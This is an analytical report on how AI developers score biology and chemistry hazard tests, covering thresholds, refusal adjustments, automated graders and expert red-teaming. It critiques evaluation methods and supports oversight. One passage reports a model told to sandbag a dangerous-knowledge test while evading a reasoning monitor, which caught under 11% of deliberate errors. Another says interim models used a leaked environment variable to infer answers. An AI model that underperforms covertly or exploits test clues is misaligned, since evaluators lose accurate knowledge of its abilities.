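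OpenAI's plans for TroubleshootingBench raise a similar doubt. OpenAI says the test may be "approaching saturation" and is considering retiring it. A test usually saturates when models get nearly everything right, yet Astra got only about half the marks. OpenAI may mean that models now score so far above the experts that the test yields no new information. If it means that scores have stopped rising, the likely causes are ambiguous questions, a faulty answer key or a grader that rejects valid answers.

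OpenAI is also considering retiring its multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. That would leave two of the current High-level tests, the virology questions and ProtocolQA. Astra scored above the threshold on one and below it on the other, so the ProtocolQA grader would then matter much more.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Astra refuses more biology questions than earlier models did, so the adjustment for refusals matters more. OpenAI applies it to outright refusals and to "safe completions", which are partial answers in which the model withholds something. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. Readers can calculate the refusal rate from the difference between the raw and adjusted scores, then use it to calculate the score by SecureBio's method.

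| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals left out | Refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The choice of method matters only for the tacit-knowledge test, which Astra fails on its raw score and passes on both adjusted scores. Astra would have passed without adjustment if it had correctly answered 10 of the 16 questions it refused. Guessing among four options would yield about four correct answers, while knowing the refused material as well as the rest would yield nearly 14. But models refuse the questions that look most dangerous, and those may also be the hardest. Astra's true score could therefore be above or below the passing mark, so the cautious choice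 is to treat the test as passed.

OpenAI uses "probes" to identify refusals. In AI research, a probe is usually a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, but OpenAI doesn't define the term in the biology section or report how often its probes make mistakes. So a second automated judge may affect the score, and readers have little information about its accuracy or the grader's.

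It is fairly easy to tell whether a model tried to answer a multiple-choice question, since a model that picks an option usually has. Free-response answers are harder to classify because a model that gives a vague reply about a failed experiment might be withholding the useful part or might not know it. The adjusted score is too high if the probes mistake ignorance for caution, which is the safer error. If they miss a reply that withholds something, the grader will probably mark it wrong, and the adjusted score is no longer an upper bound. The probes account for 15 percentage points on TroubleshootingBench. Astra passes without them, but a future model might not.

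OpenAI could have avoided most of this uncertainty by running the two troubleshooting tests on the helpful-only version of Astra, which would have left far fewer refusals to identify. It used that version for several Critical-level tests, where it had trained the released model to refuse much of the relevant material.

Neither method helps if a model deliberately gets answers wrong, which researchers call sandbagging, because the grader would be right to mark those answers wrong. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of them when GPT-5.6 Sol had the same instructions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert sandbagging.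 Astra was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI doesn't report that it deliberately got any biology questions wrong on its own initiative.

### Laboratory measurements as the answer key

OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical in biology mainly by asking whether it could help an expert design a novel pathogen. Before September 2026, OpenAI measured that ability indirectly with three tests, none of which needed a grader to read free text. Two of the tests had other problems, and OpenAI retired them in the Astra card.

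In one DNA design test, the model had to redesign a random sequence of 3,000 base pairs so that a particular transcription factor, a protein that switches genes on or off, would bind to it strongly. There were 50 such tasks for each of 11 transcription factors. Neural networks from a family called BPNet predicted how well each design would bind, but nobody made the DNA or measured the binding. The model won a task if its design beat one from Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 62 of the 550 tasks (11.27%), against a threshold of 90%.

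OpenAI expects that it will become harder to tell real progress from "simply mimicking mistakes" when BPNet's predictions are the answer key. Low scores are also hard to interpret. Ledidi improves its designs by following gradients, and programs of that type usually move towards designs that a prediction network rates highly. If Ledidi used the same networks that judged the contest, it had a large advantage over a language model, and Astra's losses would be little evidence of how well Astra understands biology.

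The second retired test did use real measurements. The model saw five similar proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target and had to work out which of them did. Exactly one did in every case, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Some interim versions inferred it from an environment variable, a setting visible to the model, that had "single_true" in its name. With that information, a model could score 20% by picking one protein at random, against a threshold of 30%. The final Astra scored 0.0%, which may reflect how many proteins it named more than its grasp of biology.

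OpenAI had also changed the thresholds for both tests between June and August. It lowered the protein binding threshold from 50% to 30%, which made it easier for a model to count as dangerous, and raised the DNA design threshold from 80% to 90%, which made it harder. OpenAI based the new figures on a survey of 20 independent experts and its own specialists' judgment. No reported score came close to any of the four thresholds, so neither change affected a result.

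The August card relied on these two tests more than any other card did. OpenAI's rule for the Critical level depended on a majority of three tests, and the updated GPT-5.6 models had already scored below the threshold on two of them, protein binding and DNA design. OpenAI skipped the third because its result couldn't change the outcome. Four weeks later, it retired the first two. The updated models would probably have stayed below the threshold on the skipped test as well, since the July version of GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.529 against a threshold of 0.600. Still, the August decision depended on one test whose answer key was another model's predictions and a second test that leaked a clue.

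OpenAI kept that third test, on virus shells, and added three that use unpublished data from outside scientists. Models can't have memorised unpublished measurements, and software can compute the score. The bracketed figures in the table are for a helpful-only version of Astra.

| Test | What the model predicts | Measure | Threshold | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus shell packaging | How well 1,100 variants of a gene-therapy virus's shell package | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
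| SHP2 protein function | How single changes to a human protein affect its activity | Share of variation explained (R²) | 0.60 | 0.40 (0.35) |
| Coronavirus cell entry | How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through receptors from 35 mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.42 (0.45) |
| Phage–plasmid evolution | Which mutations appear next as a bacterial virus and a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) evolve together | Prediction error (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 (12.58) |

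Astra scores below the Critical threshold on all four tests. Refusals don't explain the low scores, because the helpful-only version does no better on the SHP2 test and only slightly better on the last two.

These are better answer keys than BPNet's predictions, but the result still depends on human judgment because people had to choose the thresholds. For the troubleshooting tests, OpenAI could ask scientists to answer the same questions. It reports no human scores for the new tests. It set preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says repeatedly that setting them is difficult. Two runs of the same laboratory experiment also rarely match exactly, so even a perfect predictor would fall short of a perfect score. OpenAI doesn't estimate how far short, which makes it hard to say whether 0.60 is an easy target or close to the best possible score.

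Software can score only questions with measurable answers, and those questions are only indirectly related to the threat. The coronavirus experiment used existing spike proteins (the parts that attach to cells) on particles that couldn't reproduce, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is less directly relevant than the design problem it represents. In the SHP2 test, the model is given measurements for about half of the mutations and predicts the rest, which is a much narrower task than inventing something new. OpenAI argues that a model that fails the narrow task probably can't do the broad one. That seems reasonable for now, but it gives little guidance on how to interpret a pass.

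### GPT-6.2 and the return of open-ended judgment

That autumn, OpenAI kept using the same tests. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), from October, list ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and all four prediction tests. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) introduced a successor to Astra, which OpenAI again placed at High in biology. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, observed that scores had fallen slightly on the High-level tests and risen slightly on net on the Critical-level ones. He worried about sandbagging, though more as a general problem than because of these scores.

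The new card also has exploratory tests that come closer to the creative side of the Critical level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several. In Bio-Probe, a model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that the result will support a given hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that were not yet public, so the answer key is again a measurement, but the test is very small.

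In EUREKA-Bench, a model has to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts held-out results and separately grades the novelty of the approach. Experiments can't determine novelty, so a person or a model has to judge it, but it is unclear from the description that Turner reproduces which of them does.

OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to judge the most sensitive question, which was whether a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the usual restrictions would volunteer dangerous new ideas in response to minimal, open-ended prompts. The experts worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the group. Instead of a score, OpenAI published their overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats.

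## Anthropic's biology and chemistry results, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic relies on human experts more than OpenAI does. In September 2026 it concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the rare specialists a team would need to develop a novel weapon. It based this conclusion mainly on weaknesses that biologists and chemists noticed while working with the model, and less on automated tests. One of those tests, a pair of long virology tasks, is graded against a rubric, almost certainly by a model. Anthropic didn't name the grader in its cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

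Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological risks. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known chemical or biological weapons. A CB-2 model can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons of these kinds. Until spring 2026, a model could reach CB-2 by giving "significant help" to a team backed by experts. In April, Anthropic conceded that this definition, read literally, already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make any team more productive. It had adopted the current wording by June, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the new threshold as a policy change.

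The set of tests has also changed. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 covered seven biology question sets and task suites, alongside human trials and expert red-teaming. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help with known weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. By September 2026, only three of the seven remained, and Anthropic had added two tests with measured answers.

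| Test | Who or what does the marking | Check on the marking | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology tasks | An unnamed automated grader with a rubric | None reported | 0.81 and 0.87 (notable above 0.80) |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Software | Comparison of old and new versions of the test | 0.58 (experts averaged 0.221) |
| DNA synthesis screening | Automatic scoring on five criteria | None reported; Anthropic doubts the scoring | Met all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens |
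| RNA design | Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company | Same marking for 57 people | Above the people's 75th percentile |
| Virus shell packaging | Software, using laboratory results | No human scores | Above a public protein model |
| Expert red-teaming | The experts who worked with the model | No agreement figure | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology |
| Crop-defence exercise | Independent experts | No agreement figure | Specialists slightly ahead of generalists |

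### The long-form virology tasks

Anthropic developed the two virology tasks with SecureBio and the consulting firms Deloitte and Signature Science. The tasks test whether a model can plan how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish, and each gives an "end-to-end score" of up to 1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 refers readers to "prior system cards" for the details, without specifying which. This could refer to at least seven cards, from the Opus 4 card to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July.

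Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, from June, has the same reference to earlier cards, but adds that Anthropic hadn't changed how it ran the tests, apart from changes to keep tools and infrastructure compatible. Mythos 5 scored 0.91 on the second task but only 0.77 on the first, where Mythos Preview had scored 0.81 and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.82. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 usually wrote shorter answers than Opus 4.7 and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewards. It didn't think the model had become less capable.

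These two cards disclose that there is a rubric and that it favours detail, but neither names a grading model, describes its instructions or reports a comparison with human markers. A description of the grading in an older card would earn no credit under STREAM, which outside reviewers have applied to the Opus 4 card.

Anthropic's explanation of the lower score is plausible, and it was right to check the answers behind a surprising number. But CB-1 is about novices, and the missing steps might matter to them. That depends on whether the model would supply the steps when asked. In April, Anthropic described studying failed attempts at its automated tests and rewriting its prompts to fix the failures. A prompt that asked for every step might have restored Mythos 5's score, but Anthropic doesn't report trying one.

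How Anthropic chose which scores to publish could also explain part of the drop. For Mythos Preview, it tested several snapshots and reported the highest score on each test, which tends to favor lucky results. For Mythos 5, it used one early helpful-only version for all the CB-1 tests. In the Mythos 5.1 card's summary of findings, Anthropic states that it ran every test on the final snapshot, but a few pages later it says that several CB-1 scores came from an earlier helpful-only version, without specifying which ones.

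### How little it takes to move a score by 0.01

Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on the first task, 0.01 above the mark. Anthropic had described a difference four times as large between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as not meaningful.

Neither card explains how Anthropic calculates an end-to-end score. Suppose that it is simply the share of rubric points that the grader awards, and that a model truly deserves exactly 0.80. If the grader awards every deserved point and also 5% of the undeserved ones, the reported score is

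0.80 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.81

which is what Mythos 5.1 scored. If the grader also withholds 5% of the deserved points, the result is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77

which is what Mythos 5 scored. A grader that was slightly harsher on terse answers could therefore give these two scores to equally capable models.

The usual validation figures would look excellent in both cases. The generous marking would match an expert's on 99% of points, with a kappa of 0.97, and the harsher marking would match on 95%, with a kappa of 0.85. If the grader disagrees with the expert on 5% of points, Anthropic would need to compare about 1,900 points to measure the grader's net error to within 0.01. That is about 20 answers on a 96-point rubric like the one it uses for written protocols, or more if the grader's mistakes cluster in particular answers. Experts could make this comparison in a few days.

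It is unclear whether grading errors are more likely to raise or lower the score. A model that deserves about 0.80 has four times as many points to lose as to gain, so a grader that wrongly denies and wrongly awards points at the same rate will understate its score. Favouritism would raise the score, and the favouritism that Pombal and colleagues measured on a medical benchmark was up to ten times the margin here. Anthropic doesn't name the grader, so readers can't tell whether one Claude model is marking another.

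Scores can move by more than 0.01 even when no model does the marking. For the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic updated its multiple-choice virology test to support newer models' thinking and effort settings. Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 on the old version to 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful either. They hardly matter here because all four scores are more than double the experts' average.

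The narrow margin on the long-form task didn't affect how Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic already treats its most capable models as CB-1. In June it said it would do this by default, "without compelling evidence to the contrary", because of expert reports and the general strength of Mythos 5. Grading error would matter more if Anthropic ever treated a score such as 0.79 as that contrary evidence, for example to release a smaller model with lighter safeguards.

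### Automatic scoring that Anthropic has come to doubt

Anthropic is more openly critical of its DNA synthesis screening test, which SecureBio built. The test measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that assemble into pathogenic viruses while getting past the screening that gene synthesis companies use. To reach Anthropic's first level of concern, a model must succeed for all ten pathogens with at least one method. Mythos 5 succeeded for two pathogens and Mythos 5.1 for one.

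The automatic scoring makes a model look less dangerous when it rejects a valid approach and more dangerous when it passes a design that wouldn't work. Anthropic acknowledges that both can happen but doesn't estimate how often, so the true result could be higher or lower than one in ten. Experts can check a text grader by rereading answers, but the only conclusive check here would be to make the designs, which would be dangerous. The same doubt applies to older results. In April, Mythos Preview did worse on this test than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the scores alone can't show whether it was actually weaker or the scoring made it look that way.

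Anthropic also changed its definition of "high concern" between June and September. In June, a model reached that level if it evaded all the screening methods for at least one pathogen. In September, it had to meet all five criteria for all ten pathogens with every method. The June definition was odd because a model could reach the high level without reaching the low one, but the September definition is far harder to meet. Anthropic describes its update to the multiple-choice test "for transparency" but doesn't mention this change or say whether Mythos 5.1 would have met the June definition.

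Anthropic now plans to retire the test because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would be biologically viable. That is a sound reason, but it will leave only two automated tests for CB-1. The models outscored the experts on the multiple-choice test long ago, so any new information will have to come from the other test, a set of long-form tasks scored by an unnamed grader.

Anthropic has been late to find scoring problems before. For Opus 4.5, in November 2025, Anthropic and specialists from the AI company Faculty read through many transcripts from a set of six short computational biology tasks. The model crossed the lower threshold on three of the tasks. Anthropic dropped this set five months later, partly because of problems with its scorers. Reading transcripts is useful, but it evidently didn't reveal these problems in time for the November card.

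### Tests with measured answers

For CB-2, Anthropic replaced some of its older automated tests with two from Dyno Therapeutics. Both use unpublished data, so models can't have memorised the answers.

In the first, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a number from an experiment that Dyno doesn't identify. It must predict the numbers for other sequences and then design new sequences that would score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same challenge to 57 people, whom Anthropic describes as the leading edge of the US job market for machine learning in biology. They had two to three hours to complete it. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts, each with up to two hours of tool use, and Dyno marked the models and the people with the same rubric. OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it used the same rubric for models and people when it set its ProtocolQA threshold.

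Anthropic considers a result notable if the model's average score beats the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants, and it uses the best participant's score as a second threshold. Mythos 5.1 passed the first threshold on both parts of the challenge. One of its eight attempts also beat the best participant at prediction, but Anthropic doesn't report that its average did. Anthropic still concludes that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers", which is a little generous. Some of the participants may have used software from 2018. Experts taking the challenge today would have better tools, so they would probably score higher.

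The prediction score is easy to interpret because it is the rank correlation between the model's predictions and measured values. The design score is harder to assess because Anthropic defines it as the true function of the best sequence the model proposes, and a new sequence has no measured value until someone makes and tests it. If Dyno instead estimates that value with a prediction program, the score could have the same weakness as the DNA design test that OpenAI retired. Anthropic acknowledged in June that it couldn't test the model's biological designs experimentally before launch. This suggests that Dyno used a program, though Anthropic may have meant only the designs from its exercises with people.

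Since June Anthropic has also reported how well a model predicts the top 5% of sequences and how good its typical design is, because these measures separate recent models better. It still applies its thresholds to the original measures. Anthropic also runs a longer version of the test in which the model can first read eight marked reports by Mythos Preview. Earlier models gained little or nothing from this on the overall prediction score, while Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. The longer version has no human scores for comparison, because the 57 people had no earlier attempts to learn from.

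In Dyno's second test, the model estimates how likely each of 1,000 variants of a gene-therapy virus's shell is to assemble properly. Software compares the estimates with laboratory results and computes the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen working variant above a randomly chosen failing one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model, using only its own reasoning, beats a simple application of ESM-2, a public protein model.

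That threshold is now too low to be informative. Every Claude model from Sonnet 4.6 onwards has passed it, including models that Anthropic considers well short of CB-2. But GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold on OpenAI's similar test. The results may differ more because the developers set different thresholds than because the models differ.

Even so, Anthropic listed a result from the virus shell test among its three strongest pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 might be CB-2. In one version of the test, Anthropic gives the model public data on a different type of the virus, which can mislead it. Earlier models did worse with these data than without them, but Mythos 5 didn't. Anthropic took this as a sign of better scientific judgment.

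### How far apart the human markers are

Human-run trials can also produce results close to a threshold. In one, designed by Deloitte, biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus, some with a model's help and others with only the internet. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic set two warning thresholds in advance: an average score more than twice that of the internet-only group, and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. People using Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored 1.32 times as high as their internet-only group. The ratio was 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, which implies an average of about 0.339 for the internet-only group. The ratio would have reached 2 if the internet-only group had averaged 0.334.

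In April 2026 Anthropic lowered its threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, making it harder to cross. Twelve people working with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have crossed the old threshold but was well short of the new one. It would have crossed the old one only narrowly, since two or three more failures among the 216 judgments (12 protocols with 18 possible failures each) would have raised the average to 4.5. Anthropic had some grounds for the change. It had called the old thresholds highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol, and had warned that it might revise them. But Anthropic doesn't say in its account of the April trial whether people or a model graded the protocols. It also reports an average of 5.6 failures for the earlier Opus 4.5 trial, compared with 5.8 in the November card, without explaining the difference.

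Red-teaming relies even more on judgment. Specialists rate the model's help on the 0-to-4 scale. They also develop a catastrophic scenario with the model and rate the scenario's feasibility from 0 to 3. The biologists' median rating for Mythos 5.1's help was 2, the same as the overall median for Mythos Preview in April. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated Mythos 5.1 as equal or worse.

The three chemists' ratings were much further apart. Two were equivalent to a 3 (a knowledgeable expert) and one was a 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2, so the summary depends on which is used. Anthropic doesn't explain the disagreement.

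The three chemists' ratings may not be comparable, because each expert rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model. The chemist who gave the 0 may have chosen a harder problem, asked less useful questions or marked more strictly. Agreement statistics cannot separate these explanations unless several experts rate the same transcripts. Anthropic could ask the three chemists to rate one another's conversations with little extra work. That would be especially useful in chemistry, where Anthropic has no automated hazard test. For Mythos 5, Anthropic had also run a trial with ten chemists, seven with the model and three with only the internet, but the Mythos 5.1 card reports no new trial of that kind.

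Experts may also overestimate the feasibility of their own scenarios. In a separate Anthropic trial, outside experts graded plans that ten biologists had written with Mythos Preview. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and heavily dependent on the model's help, whereas most of the red-teamers judged that their own plans had only narrow gaps. The red-teamers had expertise in weapons defence that the biologists lacked, so who graded the plans doesn't fully explain the difference.

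Independent experts also graded the exercise that gave Anthropic its strongest sign that Mythos 5 might be CB-2. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist outscored all three teams with one. If the model could make up for missing expertise, it met part of the definition of CB-2.

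When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialists did slightly better. The best generalist team still beat one specialist team on every measure, and the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Anthropic thinks the generalists had largely closed the gap. But with so few teams, one unusually good biologist can change the ranking, and neither exercise included teams without the model for comparison.

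The version that people tested may also have been weaker than the one Anthropic released. Most of the testing by people used a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic suspects that this version's flaws, such as overconfident plans and a lack of new ideas, were more pronounced than the final model's. Anthropic saw similar flaws in the final model and kept its conclusion, with modestly less confidence.

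Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again placed it below CB-2. This time the teams worked on problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the model's system card. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 also places that model below CB-2. In the June crop exercise, graders had estimated an average of 72.5 days for the work done with Mythos 5. The tasks differ too much for these estimates to show whether the models are saving more time.

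Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 wasn't CB-2 but wanted to know what result would have counted as CB-2. Anthropic did publish a numerical rule for its expert ratings in April. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, had given the model a 4, Anthropic would have taken that as a meaningful sign of CB-2. The cards for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 contain no such rule. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, asks for larger human-run tests and independent risk assessments.

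## Biology and chemistry results from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI report mostly multiple-choice results in biology and chemistry. Those tests need no grader, so a developer that doesn't mention one may not have used one. But Google DeepMind also asks open-ended questions without disclosing who or what grades the answers, and Meta reports one model-graded test without naming the grader in its main text. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, named the three models that graded its free-response tests, but its biology section doesn't report any check of their grades against biologists' judgments.

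Readers need to know whether a developer didn't use an AI model to grade answers, used one and described it, or didn't disclose how it graded them. The table shows which of these applies to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

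| Developer and model | Test | Who or what did the marking | Reported check on the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Multiple choice | Answer key | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3 Pro | Open-ended questions | Not disclosed | None |
| Meta, Code World Model | Multiple choice | Answer key, after a language model extracted some badly formatted answers | None in the main text |
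| Meta, Code World Model | BioLP-Bench, open-ended | A model, not named in the main text | None in the main text |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Multiple choice | Answer key | Not applicable |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Refusals of harmful requests | An unnamed "separate model" | None |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Multiple choice | Software | Not applicable |
| Reflection AI, Beam | World-Class Biology; DNA screening tasks | Three named models | None in the biology section |
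| Reflection AI, Beam | Refusals during free-response and design tests | An unnamed "frontier model" | None in the biology section |
| Reflection AI, Beam | Refusals in its general safety tests | An unnamed language model | 600 responses, each labelled by three people |

### Google DeepMind's open-ended questions

Google DeepMind assesses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. A model reaches the first critical level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A model that crosses a separate alert threshold may reach that level before the next assessment.

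Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores alongside those of other models and people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls the level of detail moderate. Most of Google DeepMind's biology tests at the time were closed-ended. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* estimates that automatically graded question sets made up about 80% of Google DeepMind's biological risk tests, compared with 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

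In November 2025 Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and expert red-teaming. DeepMind shuffled the answer options and asked each multiple-choice question several times to reduce the effects of luck and answer position. Gemini 3 Pro improved on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology research questions, but not significantly on SecureBio's virology test.

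Google DeepMind treats multiple-choice scores as weak evidence, because the knowledge they measure is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. To explain why it placed Gemini 3 Pro below the critical level, it cites the red-teaming, the open-ended questions, an external laboratory trial and other outside testing. It doesn't cite the multiple-choice results, the only ones for which that part of the report gives scores.

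Google DeepMind summarizes its results for the open-ended questions in words, without giving a score, the number of questions or a rubric. It says the answers were generally accurate but added little to what is already on the web and lacked the detail that a poorly resourced attacker would need. It explains what it looked for in the answers but not whether experts or a model graded them, so a reviewer applying STREAM couldn't tell whether to use the criteria for human graders or those for model graders.

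The missing information matters more here than it would on a test of plain accuracy. Judging whether an answer is novel requires information about what is already available, which a model without web access might lack. A generous grader and a strict one could also reach opposite conclusions about whether the same answers give "sufficient detail". Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* examines this report and several others, including Meta's safety report for Muse Spark. Samadi argues that readers who can't follow the steps from a measured behaviour to a safety claim are left with "a summary of institutional judgement", which fairly describes these results.

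A rule change makes the summary harder to interpret. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that it had reached the critical level too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to focus more on expected real-world harm and less on capability alone. Gemini 3 Pro then fell below the alert threshold, although it did better than Deep Think on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. The new rule may well be more sensible, but without scores for both models from the same grader, readers can't separate its effect from a difference between the models.

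### Experts, averages and the later Gemini models

By August 2026 Google DeepMind was relying on expert red-teaming to place a model above the alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tested. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level because the average red-teaming score was modest and the experts had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details.

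The need for steering is a more persuasive reason than the average, because the critical level concerns people who may lack an expert's knowledge. If two experts out of ten get everything they ask for and the other eight get little, the average is low even though the model has shown that it can supply the information. The model card includes neither the individual scores nor the average. It links to a separate safety report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page directs readers to such reports for full results and to the cards for summaries.

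The same card does describe a check on automated marking, but for everyday content safety. People reviewed the responses that the automated tests had flagged and found that most were false alarms or not serious. Because the reviewers saw only flagged responses, this check can show whether the marking is too strict but can't catch harmful responses that the tests missed, which would be the more dangerous errors in a hazard test.

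Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) devotes about twelve pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, compared with about three for Gemini 3 Pro. It has separate parts on threat modelling, outside testing and deliberate underperformance. Another part is headed "Additional static evaluations", which suggests that fixed question sets are now secondary.

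### What multiple choice gains and loses

xAI's card for Grok 4.20, from April 2026, has no grading problem of this kind in biology and chemistry. All six tests are multiple choice, and each score appears beside a human baseline. Readers can even use the table to correct the text. xAI writes that Grok does worse than people on questions about genetic cloning, but the table shows Grok at 67% and people at 60%. Nobody could catch a similar slip in Google DeepMind's account of its open-ended questions.

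Multiple-choice and open-ended questions can give very different impressions of the same skill. xAI's card reports that Grok scored 79% on the original, multiple-choice ProtocolQA, exactly the human baseline. OpenAI's card reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on OpenAI's open-ended version, well below the 54% that OpenAI derived from its scientists' scores. The models, the human baselines and probably some of the questions differ, so the format may not explain the whole gap. Still, readers of the two cards would reach opposite conclusions about whether models troubleshoot failed experiments about as well as scientists do.

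Scores also depend on the type of multiple-choice question. Meta and outside experts wrote a private test of the practical knowledge behind dangerous biological work, using less harmful organisms as stand-ins. It has 200 questions with one right answer and 100 with several. Code World Model, a small open-weight coding model, scored 69.5% on the first set and 28.7% on the second. Llama 4 Maverick, another Meta model, scored 71.8% and 40.7%. The gap between the two models was about 2 points on the first set and 12 on the second, although the margins of error are wide and the two sets contain different questions. Partial knowledge of a subject is often enough to find a single right answer by elimination, but elimination helps much less when a model has to find every true statement.

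Even when a test has a fixed answer key, developers have to decide how to collect the answers. On WMDP-Chem, a public test of chemistry knowledge related to weapons, Reflection AI used software to select whichever letter from A to D its model, Beam, rated most probable straight after the question, without letting the model write anything. Reflection AI compares Beam's score of 62.4% with the 25% expected from random guessing, and describes the model's capability as "limited". xAI reports a human baseline of 43% for the same test, and 90% for Grok. Beam is a reasoning model, so preventing it from reasoning probably lowered its score.

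Developers can also use a language model in a multiple-choice test without having it grade answers. Code World Model and Llama 4 Maverick sometimes formatted their answers badly, so Meta had a language model extract their choices before software scored them. Extraction is much easier than grading, but the extractor could still pick the wrong letter from a response that discusses several options. Reflection AI had a similar problem when some models copied a dollar sign from the instructions into their answers, and it fixed this with a rule that deletes the sign, which anyone can verify.

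More seriously, multiple-choice results can no longer rule out much. Google DeepMind reasons that a low score makes it less likely that a model could help an attacker. That was useful while models scored below experts, but in Reflection AI's comparison of 13 open models on SecureBio's human pathogen test, the lowest score was 48.3%, against an expert reference of 31%. When every model outscores experts, a developer needs other evidence that its model is safe to release, and that evidence usually involves free-form answers that someone has to judge. xAI reports no such test of biological or chemical ability. It responded to its results by adding filters for requests about restricted knowledge.

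### Meta's one model-graded test

BioLP-Bench is the one Meta test here that is not multiple choice. A model has to find the mistake that would make a laboratory protocol fail, while ignoring harmless changes. Meta's only description of the grading in its main text is that the test is "open-ended and model graded".

Code World Model came second on BioLP-Bench, but last of four models in every table of Meta's multiple-choice results in biology and chemistry.

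| Model | BioLP-Bench score |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 25.0% |
| Code World Model (Meta) | 17.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | 12.5% |

Code World Model's lead over Qwen3-Coder is larger than the margins of error. The model may be better at finding mistakes than at choosing among options. But if Meta used one of its own models as the grader, bias toward Meta's models could also have produced a five-point lead. If the grader was an OpenAI model, it might instead have exaggerated gpt-oss-120b's lead, which would make Meta's model seem to add less to what was already available.

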